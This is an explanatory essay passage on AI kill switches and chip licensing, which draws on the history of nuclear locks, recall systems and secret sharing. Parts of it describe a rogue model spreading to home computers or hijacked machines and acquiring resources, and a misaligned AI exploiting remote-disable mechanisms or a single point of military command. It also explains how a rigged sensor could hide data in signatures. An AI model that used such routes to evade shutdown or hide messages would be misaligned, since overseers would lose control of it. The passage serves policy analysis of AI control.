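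Encrypting a model so that it runs only on approved devices is the closest AI equivalent of a weapon that is useless to its captor. This restriction would also make an off-switch practical again, because the devices' licenses could expire, as with other chip controls. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the second processor could block the chip unless its owner installed a firmware update every three months or so, an interval that the rule-makers could shorten in a crisis. However, they also describe using the same hardware to give another country permanent access to a model, which the developer could not revoke. Encryption therefore makes a kill switch possible but does not provide one by itself.

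WIRED reported an early demonstration of the technology in 2024. Some AI chips already offer hardware encryption, though Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that it did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave their lowest readiness grade to a closely related idea, models that can run only on specific hardware. That grade means that the idea lacked even a functional prototype or that important parts were still undefined.

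The protection fails once a single unencrypted copy of the weights leaks. A chip smuggler may have to break thousands of locks, but a thief who extracts one full set of weights can copy it for almost nothing. A large model usually runs across several chips, so the thief might have to open several enclosures, which a nation-state may be able to do. An employee who copied the weights before anyone encrypted them would not have to open any.

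Encryption can't help with weights that developers have already published either. Gomes would keep open models available, partly because many countries cannot train their own, and put the safeguards in the chips that run them. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware without these safeguards is a problem for the proposal. It would work best for large models that need the newest chips and worst for small ones that run on a home computer.

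### What an emergency shutdown needs besides a switch

If plain copies escape, the authorities first have to find the machines running them. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing network addresses and using tools that recognize AI-written text. In a favorable case, the copies would be in a few data centers that officials could quickly find and switch off. If the copies were on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, finding them could be "effectively impossible".

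Meanwhile, the authorities would try to keep the model from spreading and acquiring resources. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people. Barnett and colleagues also suggest fixing software vulnerabilities in advance and running publicity campaigns to persuade people not to cooperate with a rogue system.

Their last resorts are shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, or using pervasive cyberweapons. They are unsure that any of these would stop a model that had spread widely outside data centers. A blackout would also hurt everyone who depended on the power, including hospitals and the people searching for copies of the model.

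Officials can't switch off a data center they don't know about, so much of the work has to happen before an emergency. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers or inspecting data centers, but they consider location tracking built into the chips far from ready. The AI Kill Switch Act would require none of this, since its emergency orders apply only to the company operating the system. Barnett and colleagues also recommend fail-safes for power grids, stock markets and supply chains, which could limit the damage even if some copies of the model kept running.

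## Who holds the switch, and who will accept it

The always/never problem arises because a device that stops a thief can also stop a soldier with a lawful order. Suppose a lawful order has to pass five controls in turn, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking it (an invented figure). The chance that at least one blocks it is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

Each added control makes unauthorized use harder but also makes the weapon more likely to fail in wartime. During the Cold War, most of the effort went into ensuring that authorized launches would succeed. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, judged that the resources devoted to countering accidental or unauthorized launches were negligible by comparison.

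### How the military came to accept locks

The armed services resisted permissive action links (PALs) for years, even after Kennedy's 1962 order. They came to accept the locks partly because locks gave them more freedom. In a crisis, commanders want to scatter their weapons so that an enemy can't destroy or capture them all at once, but scattered weapons are harder to guard. Locks let commanders scatter the weapons while Washington kept control of their use.

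Even so, deployment was slow. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs. Installing the rest took two more years, and by then many of the locks were old models. The Navy held out longer. Frankel noted in 1990 that thousands of weapons on US ships had no PALs and depended entirely on human procedures. The Navy has since added a coded control to its missile submarines.

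Installing a lock doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, kept its Minuteman codes at 00000000 until 1977 and lied about it to successive presidents and defense secretaries. Anderson repeats the claim in *Nuclear Command and Control*, but adds that others say this was only the use-control code. The Air Force has denied ever using eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

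If Blair is right, the lock was useless because its operators didn't want it. The operator of a licensed AI chip would find it harder to make the lock useless, since the chip accepts only licenses signed with the regulator's key. But the regulator could still weaken the lock by signing licenses that lasted for years if it was afraid of idling data centers.

Britain put more weight on ensuring that its weapons could always be used when needed. Anderson explains that the British government worried that, under American doctrine, an attack that killed the President and every lawful successor could leave a submarine commander unable to arm the weapons. British submarines therefore carry the arming material in safes that the officers control, along with a letter from the Prime Minister about when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire without a code from London. This keeps the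 deterrent working after the government is gone, but it relies on the judgment of a few officers.

### No way to call a missile back

Nobody can recall or deactivate an American land-based, sea-based or cruise missile once it has been launched. This was a deliberate choice, according to *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024). A missile on a test flight usually carries explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if it strays off course. Strategic Air Command refused to put such explosives on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to detonate the whole force in flight. General Thomas Power, one of its early commanders, feared that people with inside knowledge could use such a mechanism to "dud" the weapons.

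In the 1971 Accidents Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident or without authorization. Frankel searched military and contractors' archives for an official study of how to do this after launch and found none.

Frankel thought a destruct system could be made safe against enemies. Each missile would hold a random 32-bit code, one of about 4.3 billion possibilities, and would accept only a few attempts to enter it. Even with 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing the code would be about 1 in 43 million.

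Espionage was harder to rule out. Frankel suggested storing the codes at separate centers and splitting each code between two or more of them. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had remarked that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk", but Frankel accepted that no principle could reduce the risk to zero.

Disarming a missile's warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but the target country couldn't tell that it had worked and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted an explosion that the country could detect.

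Allen and Levin argue that modern cryptography has removed the old objection. Crews could load the abort codes immediately before launch, so an enemy who knew the design still wouldn't know the key. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the continental United States to Russia, and radio signals could reach it for most of that time. These arguments hold up well against an outsider who guesses codes, but less well against Power's insider. An error in a mechanism fitted to every missile could also disable the whole force.

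Armed forces that depended on licensed AI chips would have a similar worry, because an enemy could attack the office that renews the licenses.

### Locks on other people's machines

Kennedy put locks on his own government's weapons. A chip lock would instead restrict a customer, often a foreign one, who had bought the chip and would need permission to use it throughout its working life.

China raised this objection in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied in August that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. It also rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature, which is optional and controlled by the user.

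Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying this, but people who favor chip controls share the security concern. Sastry and colleagues, who described the renewable chip certificate, warn that malicious actors or even misaligned AI systems could use a mechanism for disabling chips remotely to disrupt computing infrastructure. They think such mechanisms may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

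The American offers of nuclear control technology to rival states are a more encouraging precedent, but they were easier to accept than a licensed chip would be. A country that builds its own PALs keeps its own codes, whereas the buyer of a licensed chip would depend on a code held abroad. Moscow still declined American PAL know-how in 1971.

Arms-control engineers have worked on equipment that has to satisfy two suspicious governments. Anderson describes seismic sensors that each side would place in concrete-filled holes at the other's test sites to monitor a nuclear test ban. If one country built the sensors, the other would suspect hidden functions. One remedy is for the builder to supply several devices and let the other side take apart a random sample. Chip buyers could take apart a random sample too, and a switch built into every chip would be in any sample they chose. But they would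 have to recognize it among tens of billions of transistors, and firmware could change after the inspection.

A monitoring device can also reveal more than it should. Under President Carter, the United States proposed moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviets couldn't target them. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report one binary digit, showing whether a missile was there, with a digital signature to prove that the report was genuine. But ten extra digits could identify the silo, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The signature method used a random number, so a rigged sensor could try different numbers until the signature contained the ten digits identifying its silo. A signature method that leaves no random choice would prevent this. A chip that reports its location to a foreign government would need similar scrutiny, since its signed messages could carry a customer's secrets.

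### Tracking chips without stopping them

The *Chip Security Act*, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or an on-site audit.

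The toughest option is a ping, in which the chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Light travels 3,000 kilometers in ten milliseconds. If a signed reply comes back within that time, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

When kill switches come up, supporters of the act say that a location check can't disable a chip. They are right about the check itself, since a chip that fails it keeps computing. But the check requires each chip to prove its identity to an outsider, which a licensing system would also need. Foreign buyers might reasonably wonder whether a later law would add a way to disable the chips.

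Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the act is too weak. It calls for "periodic" rather than surprise audits, so a company that knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

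Nvidia has since adopted some tracking of its own. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its monitoring software. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

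The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had just signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported on December 4 in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's approval was the last that lawmakers needed to attach the *Chip Security Act* and two other bills to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it had passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

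The other two bills would restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Beijing objected to all three in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### When the buyer is the Pentagon

The US government has raised a similar objection as a customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

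The legal position isn't settled. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. But the Pentagon's worry is understandable, because a military that relies on a model doesn't want the supplier to be able to change or withdraw it during an operation. A foreign company asked to buy chips that need American permission could make the same argument.

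### Sharing the switch

One remedy is to ensure that no single government or company holds the switch. In the late 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet strike on the country's leaders would leave American weapons intact but locked. Secret sharing, which splits a code among several holders so that enough of them together can recover it, gave the planners a backup way to unlock them.

To require three people instead of two, a designer can replace the line with a parabola, because it takes three points to fix one. Suppose the code is 7 and the curve is

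y = 7 + 2x + x².

Five authorities receive the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of them can work out where the curve crosses the axis at x = 0. For the first three, the calculation is

3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7.

Two authorities can't find the code, because a parabola through their two points could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic so that a partial set of points reveals nothing about the code. Anderson shows that the rules can also give some people more weight. For example, unlocking a weapon might take two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals.

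AI chips would need a related method called a threshold signature, in which several authorities jointly sign a license without ever assembling the whole key. If three of five authorities must sign each license, three refusals stop the chips, whereas one refusal is enough if all five must sign.

The always/never problem returns in the choice of that number. Suppose each authority has an independent 10% chance of being offline when a license is due, and each authority's key has an independent 10% chance of having been stolen. (Both figures are invented.)

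| Signatures required, out of five | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance that outages block a license | Chance that a thief can sign one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Five | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |
| Three | Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five | One | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |

Requiring signatures from three of five authorities is a sensible compromise if the main dangers are outages and theft, but it does less to settle political disputes. A Chinese data center would be safe from an American cutoff only if three of the authorities would keep signing over American objections, but the United States would want three that would refuse if it had good evidence of a dangerous project. The five authorities can't satisfy both governments in a serious dispute, so the governments would end up arguing about who gets a seat.

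Sastry and colleagues see a related danger in joint approval of large training runs. Joint approval would make it harder for a single developer to take a reckless step, but it could also give enormous power to every party with a veto. They point out that well-meant veto rights have blocked desirable projects in other fields. The parties would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and some of that information is commercially sensitive.

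Approval would have to be largely automatic if chips renewed their licenses as often as Petrie's design requires. Each authority would probably run a computer that signed renewals by default, and the people in charge might assume someone else was watching for trouble.

The US Air Force had that problem in 2007. It is tempting to think that if one person misses an error one time in ten, five people checking will all miss it only one time in 100,000, and Anderson reports that the Air Force thought so too. But a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a plane bound for Louisiana, and every check failed:

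- Handlers in the storage area relied on an out-of-date schedule.
- The ground crew moved the missiles before the inspection had finished.
- Crew members didn't look through the glass portholes that would have shown whether the warheads were real.
- The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control center checked them.
- The navigator didn't inspect the wing that carried the live missiles.

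The warheads were missing for 36 hours, including nine hours on an unguarded runway in Louisiana. The airmen had replaced the official procedures with their own informal checklist. The figure of 1 in 100,000 holds only if people fail independently, but they relax when they expect others to catch mistakes. Five authorities that used the same signing software, or relied on the same intelligence report, could also fail together.

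### Safeguards that leaders resist

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026) applies nuclear command safeguards to armed forces that use AI. Human soldiers generally obey orders, but they can question a strange order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. If AI systems replace them at every level and obey perfectly, whoever controls the top of the chain of command controls everyone and everything below it. A hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system would then have to capture only one point.

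Torges divides the nuclear safeguards into three groups. "Integrity of command" means that forces act only on genuine orders, for instance by checking cryptographic codes. "Containment" limits how much of the force any one compromised commander or system can reach. "Soundness of command" checks the orders themselves, for instance by requiring a second person to agree or letting subordinates refuse illegal ones. Torges argues that leaders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment measures, which protect their control, but often resist soundness measures, which constrain them and usually require their consent.

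The history of PALs largely fits this argument. A president ordered the locks, which strengthened presidential control over distant officers, and the officers resisted until they gained something from the locks too. The decision not to build a recall system fits less well, because such a system would have given the President more control after launch. Officials rejected it because they feared an enemy would use it, which suggests that leaders may also turn down a safeguard that serves their interests if they don't trust its security.

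A government would find it easier to accept an AI kill switch that it holds over companies than one that a company holds over it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult certain officials about a shutdown, but would not let them veto it. The Pentagon refused to let Anthropic limit what the department could do with Claude.

Soundness checks have mattered in practice. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Anderson recounts that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The rules on board required three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The American two-person rule applies at every level below the President.
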